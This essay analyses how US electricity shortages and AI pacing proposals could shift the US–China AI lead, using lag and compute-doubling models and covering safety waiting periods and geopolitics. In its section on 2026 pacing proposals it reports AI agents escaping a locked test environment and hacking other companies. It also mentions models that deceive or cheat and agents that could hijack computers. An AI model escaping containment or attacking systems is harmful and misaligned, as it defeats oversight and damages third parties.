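Suppose each major Moonshot model arrives two months behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other Chinese company releases a better one in between. If Moonshot released a major model every six months, China's lag would range from two to eight months and average five. If it released one every 12 months, the lag would range from two to 14 months and average eight. The lag would grow further if having less compute kept Moonshot from getting within two months of the frontier at each release.

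This forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes a complete loss of access. Moonshot depends more on foreign data centers than some of its rivals do, but it is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data center of its own that uses Chinese chips, although the new rule could still push GLM-5.5 into 2027. The rule took effect just as US companies were making distillation harder, so it will be difficult to attribute any slowdown in the coming months to either one alone.

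### Dependence on a moving US frontier

Since 2023, Chinese developers have always had a stronger US model to learn from. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. The Chinese developers' record therefore shows how fast they can follow, but not whether they could advance as fast without a US model ahead of them.

If US progress stopped, Chinese developers wouldn't slow down immediately, because they could keep distilling the best available US models and studying published methods until they caught up. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that both groups have been gaining about 24 points a year, with open models 8 points behind. At that pace, Chinese developers would catch up in four months, and at half that pace, in eight. They would also have to match whatever US companies had built but not released, which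 they can't distill.

Chinese developers would find it easier to catch up with US models than to overtake them. A developer can use distillation to copy what a better model does well, but distilling a weaker or equal model does little to help with problems that neither model can solve. A Chinese developer in the lead would also have to find out for itself which new ideas work and run the failed experiments that US companies now run, so China's shortage of chips would matter more than it does today. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own designs suggest that Chinese developers would keep improving their models, but probably more slowly than they have while following US companies.

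## When a US delay changes who is first and when it changes the date

A small model shows when a US power shortage changes the leader and when it changes only the date. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast, and it has three inputs:

- L is China's lag, in months.
- d is the US delay, in months.
- f is the share of that delay that also slows Chinese developers, because they learn from US models. If f is 0, China stays on its own schedule. If f is 1, every month lost in the United States costs China a month too.

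Count time from the month when US developers would have reached some level of capability without a shortage. With the shortage, they reach it at month d. Chinese developers would have reached it at month L, and now reach it at month L + f·d. Therefore:

slip in the first arrival = min(d, L + f·d)

China is first if d(1 − f) > L

The table uses a lag of seven months, the average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

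| US delay, months | Share passed on | US arrives | China arrives | First arrival slips by | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | month 4 | month 7 | 4 months | US, by 3 months |
| 12 | 0 | month 12 | month 7 | 7 months | China, by 5 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | month 12 | month 13 | 12 months | US, by 1 month |
| 18 | 0.5 | month 18 | month 16 | 16 months | China, by 2 months |

A US delay shorter than China's lag changes only the date, whatever the value of f. A longer delay changes who is first only if China escapes enough of it. If half of the delay reaches China, the United States keeps the lead until its delay passes 14 months, and by then the world has waited more than a year longer.

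The claim that a shortage changes who is first more than it changes the date needs even stronger conditions. The US delay must be long, and China must hardly depend on the United States. In the second row, the lead swings by 12 months, from seven months in favor of the United States to five in favor of China, while the date slips by only seven. In general, the lead swings by d(1 − f) months, where d is the US delay and f is the share of it that reaches China. If a quarter of the delay reaches China, the lead moves more than the date only when the US delay is longer than 14 months. If half or more reaches China, the date always moves at least as much as the lead.

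### How much China depends on the US frontier

Nobody has measured f, but there is some evidence about it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up with rivals that have more. It can find better methods itself, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the output of their models. Only the first can put it ahead, because the other two depend on a rival already being ahead.

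Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Training on a rival's output also saves a lot of compute. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold compute disadvantage. If Chinese developers owe their short lag mainly to these methods, f is high.

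Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access to US models wouldn't slow Chinese developers much. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' output, and thinks such data mainly gives a model a starting point. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that this can work without training on another model's reasoning, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write out solutions, as US companies do, but they train on US models' output because it is cheaper.

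That is a good reason to doubt that f is close to 1. But Beren's argument covers only distillation, and Chinese developers can also skip some experiments by seeing which US ideas worked. Moonshot's reported trouble with US safeguards against distillation suggests that f isn't zero either. However, Epoch AI found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

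The value of f probably rises as China gets closer to the frontier. Suppose US progress stopped for 12 months. Chinese developers could spend the first seven months catching up with existing US models at their usual pace. If they then advanced at half that pace, because they had nobody to learn from, they would be two and a half months ahead when US progress resumed, instead of five. US developers could then copy them, which is easier when Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

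### Converting missing compute into months

A power shortage is more likely to leave US developers with less compute than they planned than to stop them completely. If compute normally doubles every D months, a developer with half of its planned compute has what it should have had D months earlier. With a quarter, it is two doublings behind. For a lasting shortfall of a share s:

d = D × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

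The doubling time, D, depends on what one measures. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, and its power capacity every ten. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled every nine months. If D is seven months, a 20 percent shortfall delays US developers by about two months, and a 50 percent shortfall by seven. If D is ten months, those delays are about three months and ten months.

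Suppose China is seven months behind the US and none of the US delay reaches it. If compute doubles every seven months (D), China takes the lead when the US compute shortfall exceeds 50 percent. If D is ten months, the threshold falls to 38 percent. Faster growth makes a shortfall less harmful because developers make up the missing compute sooner.

The formula also explains why data centers can wait for years while the frontier slips by much less. If waits like the four to seven years Newkirk and colleagues cite for gas turbines held up a fifth of the planned compute and the rest arrived on time, the frontier would slip by only two or three months. If half of all new data centers opened six months late, compute would fall roughly 18 percent short, and if D is nine, the frontier would slip by less than three months.

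Epoch AI's high test case of 100 GW for US AI by 2030 gives a more realistic example. If the grid supplied 8 to 10 of the 16 GW needed each year and companies did nothing to fill the gap, they would have 61 to 71 GW at the end of 2030, a shortfall of about 30 to 40 percent. On the planned path, power would grow almost fivefold in five years and efficiency more than fivefold, so compute would double about every 13 months. At that rate, the shortfall would delay US compute by six to nine months, about as long as China's lag. If on-site generation, demand response and foreign data centers filled half the gap, the delay would be three or four months, and the United States would still be first.

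The same supply would fall much further short of SemiAnalysis's demand forecast. But in that forecast the United States builds much faster, which would probably also widen its lead. If the United States fell short of the forecast, its developers would lose part of that larger lead before they lost the one they have now.

All these examples assume the shortfall stays at the same percentage. A shortage that slows growth year after year is much more serious. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows the difference using the AI evaluator METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon of frontier models had been doubling every seven months. Halving every model's horizon would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by one doubling, or 0.6 years,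 while making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

The delay from even a mild slowdown accumulates. If a shortage reduced the growth of US compute from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to a little over eleven, and each year of planned progress would take 15 months. The delay would reach seven months after almost three years. The United States could therefore lose the lead through a shortage that looks tolerable in any one year, if the shortage lasted long enough and China kept to its schedule.

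### Whether China would have enough compute to lead

The United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If US compute stopped growing entirely and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to draw level:

log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 years

If China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would still need a little over two years.

US compute could grow even without any new electricity, because companies could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If US compute grew by 40 percent a year, in line with gains in chip efficiency, and China's doubled every year, China would need about five and a half years to catch up. Replacing chips that quickly would be expensive, but companies with no power for additional chips would have a strong reason to do it.

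This calculation shows a weakness in the thresholds above. Even with half its planned compute, the United States would have three and a half times as much as China. China could lead at that point only if its developers made better models with less than a third of the compute.

A sevenfold compute gap is 2.8 doublings, which would correspond to a lag of 20 to 28 months with D at seven or ten months. The measured lag is about seven months, so Chinese developers make up the remaining 13 to 21 months in other ways. They could keep that advantage after taking the lead if it comes mostly from their own methods and from concentrating compute in a few projects, but it would shrink as they drew level if it comes mostly from learning from US developers. Without any such advantage, China would take the lead only if the US shortfall exceeded six-sevenths, or 86 percent.

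The AI Futures Project forecast a lag of only three to six months partly because it assumed China would concentrate its compute in one national project. China's compute is still divided among several developers, so concentration can't explain the lag observed so far.

### A different lag

The thresholds depend heavily on L:

| Lag, months | f = 0, D = 7 | f = 0, D = 10 | f = 0.5, D = 7 | f = 0.5, D = 10 |
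|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 24% | 55% | 43% |
| 7 | 50% | 38% | 75% | 62% |
| 12 | 70% | 56% | 91% | 81% |

Each percentage is the lasting US shortfall above which China would take the lead.

Some recent estimates support a short lag. Epoch AI found a four-month lag for open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. If Chinese developers were four months behind and did not depend on US developers, a US shortfall of a quarter to a third would be enough to put them in the lead.

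But these estimates measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago US AI models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The model's input should be the forward-looking lag, which is how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best US model. The two lags differ if either country's pace changes. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to five months behind by the backward-looking measure, but that Chinese developers would take about nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April.

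Chinese developers may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale six and a half months after Mythos Preview and roughly matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. scaling01 had rated Fable 5.1's predecessor almost level with Mythos Preview, but on a different index, Epoch AI's, where Chinese models tend to do worse.

Export controls could lengthen China's lag again. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that it may be widening. Even a gradual widening would offset part of a US delay. In the earlier example, slower compute growth delayed US developers by three months for every year of planned progress. If chip controls delayed Chinese developers by two months over the same period, the US lead would shrink by only one month per year of planned progress, and a seven-month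 lead would last for seven such years.

### Putting training first

Companies can also protect the development of their best models by prioritizing training and research over serving users when power is scarce. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the US power industry's research institute, reports that OpenAI and Google have divided power about equally between training and serving. A company with that split could absorb a 20 percent loss of compute by cutting the compute it uses for serving by 40 percent. It would lose revenue, but its training wouldn't slow down at first.

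A company can keep training on schedule by serving users less only if the shortfall is moderate. With a 50 percent shortfall, it would have to stop serving users altogether. The lost revenue would also leave it with less money for its next data center, so the delay would come later.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. They may already have made much of that shift. Larger training runs would also partly displace experiments if compute for experiments didn't grow too.

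### Better algorithms

If researchers can keep improving algorithms without more compute, a compute shortfall causes a shorter delay. Suppose that each year compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become six times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute, or a doubling about every three months. Having half the planned compute would then delay the US by three months, compared with nine if only compute were growing, and China would take the lead only if the US shortfall reached nearly 80 percent.

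Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows steadily, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the rate at which time horizons grow.

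In this model, a lasting shortfall also delays algorithmic progress. Once algorithms reflect the smaller number of experiments, the delay equals the one the formula gives, so having half the compute causes a delay of the full D months. Including researchers' labor in the model changes little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with labor included, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

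A test of part of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line that flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the link between compute and capability, but doesn't show whether finding better algorithms takes more compute.

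*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that falls between the two assumptions. It equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 50 percent shortfall in compute would set the United States back by about three and a half to seven months.

### AI that speeds up its own research

The model treats the lag as a fixed number of months, which would no longer be reasonable if AI began to do most AI research. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can use more copies of better models for their own research, and could pull away even if the ratio of US to Chinese compute stayed the same. Whichever country reached that stage first could gain a lead that no longer depended on the original lag.

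How fast it would pull away depends on how much research needs compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes there is a good chance that a lack of additional hardware wouldn't stop AI from continuing to accelerate its own progress. The model from Whitfill and colleagues assumes that such acceleration can't happen without more hardware.

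The AI Futures Project takes a middle view. It estimates that multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share compute for experiments. But at that pace, a seven-month lead would equal more than 14 years of progress at today's rate.

A short US delay before that stage could therefore matter a great deal, but mainly if it let China get there first. If China were seven months behind, a six-month delay would leave US developers one month ahead at the start of the acceleration. They could then widen that lead if they had enough power to keep their research running.

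### Published estimates of delay

The longest published estimates of delay come from a general slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from around 2028. They estimate that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI able to complete them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. The delays would be longer if the flattening they saw in the Llama and Qwen results continued.

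If the US were delayed by four years and China trailed by seven months, China would take the lead unless its own delay were more than 85 percent as long. In this forecast, though, the delay comes from slower spending rather than a lack of electricity, and disappointing returns would probably discourage Chinese investors too. The forecast also assumes that time horizons would otherwise double every seven months. According to scaling01, they were doubling about every four months by July 2026, so US developers may reach month-long tasks before compute growth slows.

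Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want returns before funding the next increase. Together, these waits would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Electricity accounts for only part of that delay, and China would wait even longer for advanced chip factories.

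Estimates of the delay from power shortages alone are much shorter. Epoch AI forecasts a delay of months rather than years. Even if every US site were six months late, the United States would keep one month of a seven-month lead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI capabilities and risks, is more optimistic. It judges that the US is probably building enough power plants and links between data centers for training runs of about 10 GW, and that energy probably won't stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. The largest training runs would then stay close to schedule, but companies might still lack power to run experiments and serve users.

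Sales of AI chips don't yet show a clear slowdown. The computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which hadn't contributed to its reported sales by July 2026.

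## What a narrower US lead would mean for the race and for safety

A developer seven months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. With a one-month lead, it couldn't, and it would have a reason to cut testing short if it expected the rival to overtake it. A power shortage would narrow the US lead over China and so leave US developers less time for safety work.

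In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong by spending an extra year or two on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying, as today's models do.

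Even one year is longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could probably get this only by agreement with China. Amodei thinks US companies can slow down usefully and still stay ahead.

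### Whether companies would spend a lead on caution

Several competing companies share the US lead. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it well before any Chinese company did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. With a seven-month national lead, one company could pause for seven months without losing its place only if its American rivals paused too. Amodei notes that some ways of coordinating are legally difficult and would need government support.

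Anthropic has delayed some work for safety without such an agreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. A seven-month lead over China would have allowed a 90-day wait, so competition at home probably limited the wait more than competition from China did.

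A lead can also tempt its holder to press on, because the leading company attracts money and researchers and may believe that a little more speed will make it impossible to catch. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can push others harder toward safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's attempt to lead makes its rivals race and Anthropic could set an example from second place.

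Governments may behave the same way. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how countries compete over AI. In its model, a government that judges itself by its rival's AI power has a reason to expand its own supply of chips and electricity and to damage the rival's. A bigger US lead could therefore provoke a bigger Chinese effort. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can't show how strong that reaction would be.

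### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

A week later, employees of the leading US developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people signed at first, including senior executives, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,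 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Amodei did ask for one in September, and in November he outlined a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block a model's training or release. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no one could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

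Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. They call for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans, can surpass people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that this plan has no waiting period and names no one to enforce it, whereas Amodei wants an agency that could stop a training run.

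### A 90-day wait and a seven-month lag

A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the seven-month average lag and the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in 2026. It is longer than the 52 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed when it went on sale.

But the wait would apply to one model after another, and developers would keep working in the meantime. Lifland modeled the combined effect, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In the model, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of wide ranges.

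If China were seven months behind and kept to its schedule, the United States would still reach both milestones first. If China were only four months behind, a five-month US delay would put China ahead by a month at the second milestone. China would be less likely to take the lead if US delays also slowed Chinese developers, or if tighter chip controls put them further behind.

The wait could also help Chinese developers if a US company sold access to a new model before it could use the model in its own research. A Chinese developer that got around the company's safeguards could train on the model's answers straight away. The US company could prevent this by delaying the release too, but it would lose revenue.

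A power shortage would make it harder to wait without losing the lead. In the earlier example, where the United States filled half of its power gap, the shortage took three or four months off the US lead by the end of 2030. Adding the three and a half to five months from Lifland's model brings the total to six and a half to nine months, about as long as the average lag. The true total would probably be lower because the delays would overlap. A late data center sets a company back less if the company is already waiting to use a new model.

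### Choosing to pause and running out of power

A power shortage has one advantage over a voluntary pause, in that it slows US companies without requiring them to agree or trust each other. But it slows them unevenly, because the richest can buy turbines or build data centers abroad. It also ends when the power equipment arrives, whether or not anyone has made the models safer.

A power shortage also doesn't direct the extra time toward safety. When Anthropic postponed its training run, it reassigned people to security. A company that can't get enough power is more likely to assign people to finding more. Safety research also needs compute to test models and train experimental ones, and a company short of compute may cut that work before it cuts the research that improves its next product. A rule requiring tests before each new training run could prevent this, but the safety benefit would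 then come from the rule rather than the shortage.

The effect of a delay also depends on what work stops. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A power shortage that delayed one large training run might likewise set them back very little. A shortage that also cut experiments would set them back further, but if companies had kept buying chips and could switch on many of them at once, progress could jump when the power arrived, leaving safety researchers little time to adjust.

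### What people use the power argument to support

Companies that build data centers cite the prospect of a narrower US lead when they ask for faster permits and more power plants. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the White House announced its support for more data centers together with a voluntary safety accord. The safety case for more power is that US companies could spend longer on testing without falling behind. But they could just as well use the power to train the next model sooner, and competition among them encourages that.

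Both sides of the dispute over chips also use this argument. If China can't use its spare power because it lacks chips, that is a reason to tighten export controls. Amodei supports three bills that would do so. In Mowshowitz's summary, his answer to worries about China is that Washington has other ways to slow it down and that the US advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang concludes the opposite, that controls can't work against a country with so much electricity. In the Asia Society paper, the technology executive Alvin Graylin adds that controls push China to build its own chips, which will leave Washington with less to bargain with later. He wants controls only on technology with clear military uses or that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, though he accepts that some controls would give the US more time if the two countries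 went to war. He also argues that US developers can absorb Chinese advances because Chinese companies publish their models. This helps less while Chinese models trail, and it lasts only as long as the companies keep publishing.

People also cite the narrow lead as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned in June that overregulation could cost the United States a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). By September he was telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves, and he wanted them held in check by product liability rather than a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He has called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is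 supposed to restrain (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

The charge has some merit. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its US rivals when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. Karpf concludes that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, which is an argument for an independent regulator.

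Sacks's concern about China is harder to reconcile with his advice to the companies. A month they give up voluntarily narrows the lead as much as a month they lose to regulation. His position makes sense if he expects companies to stop only for as long as they need to and regulators to hold them back for longer. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. Liability alone is limited in a catastrophe because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

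Graylin rejects the premise that China would race ahead while the United States regulated. He points out that Chinese authorities review models before public release and require companies to get approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Those rules slow Chinese developers, but they weren't designed to limit how capable a model becomes, so they don't show that China would join a slowdown.

### How each country might react

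A power shortage encourages US companies to build data centers abroad, but a waiting period required by law need not, because the law could apply to US companies wherever they keep their chips. Foreign sites also carry risks, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centers as an example.

If Chinese officials decided that electricity was the main limit on US AI, they would have a reason to make the shortage worse. China is a major supplier of batteries, transformers and refined minerals, and in 2025 it responded to US tariffs by requiring licenses to export several rare-earth metals. Restrictions on grid equipment would do the most harm while US companies were rushing to add power. But as with solar panels, Washington could retaliate by withholding more chip technology, so until its own chip industry catches up, China might gain more by threatening restrictions than by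 imposing them.

A narrower lead could make it easier for the US and China to negotiate limits on frontier AI. When one country is far ahead, it has little reason to accept limits, and the other has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it behind. If the two were nearly equal, both could accept the same limit without giving up much.

Yet the same closeness makes cheating more rewarding. If the United States were seven months ahead and discovered a secret Chinese training run, it might still have time to respond. With a one-month lead, it could safely agree to stop only if it had much better ways to check what China was doing.

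Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls, and he welcomed a hotline that the White House has set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, US developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. A power shortage would weaken both parts of that plan. Chinese officials might take a US pause less seriously if they thought the companies lacked the power to train models anyway, and resuming slowly depends on having a lead.

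Graylin thinks Washington has misread the situation as a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a repeated game, he argues, each country can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. He prefers the stag hunt as a model, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. A hunter who trusts the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

The stag hunt fits safety limits fairly well, since neither country can make the world safe by restraining only its own developers. It fits Graylin's own example, in which superintelligence is the stag, less well because one country might be able to build superintelligence alone. A government also can't copy the other side's last move without seeing it, and it might not learn of a secret training run until the model was finished.

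### Whether being first matters

Graylin's larger objection is that the AI race has no finish line, though the United States is preparing for one. He thinks a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model for a few months. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as comparable US ones. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so its ranking is weak evidence of which models large companies or governments use.

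Graylin's military example is stronger. Approving a model for the most sensitive US defense work can take over 12 months, and he cites reports that the US military planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If armed forces take more than a year to adopt a model, a seven-month lead in building models may never become a military advantage. He also argues that even if the United States built superintelligence first, it could turn a brief lead into lasting dominance only by attacking China with an untested system, and that China would retaliate.

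People who expect a decisive lead reply that the past is a poor guide once AI does most AI research. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models help to build their successors. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. A country that got such agents a few months before its rival might use them to find and repair weak points in its own networks, or to attack its rival's. It could do either without waiting for a year of military approvals if its government thought the matter urgent enough.

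The two sides disagree mainly about whether a lead would widen by itself. If rivals can still copy advances within months, Graylin is probably right that the lead will be worth little unless a country puts its models to use. If automated research lets the leader pull away, reaching that stage first could matter more than any amount of earlier adoption. Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments building powerful AI first and his fear of moving too fast both make most sense in the second case.

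Clancy and Naugle's proposed measure of national AI power allows for both views. It counts the compute a country can use to run AI and the number of frontier models it has in the newest and earlier generations. They compare this to air power, where a country with only a few of the latest jets is weaker than one that also has a large, experienced force.

By a measure like that, a power shortage could hurt the United States before it changed who had the best model. If companies served fewer users to save power for training, US developers could still release frontier models on schedule. But American businesses and agencies could have less AI to use, and foreign customers could turn to cheaper Chinese models.
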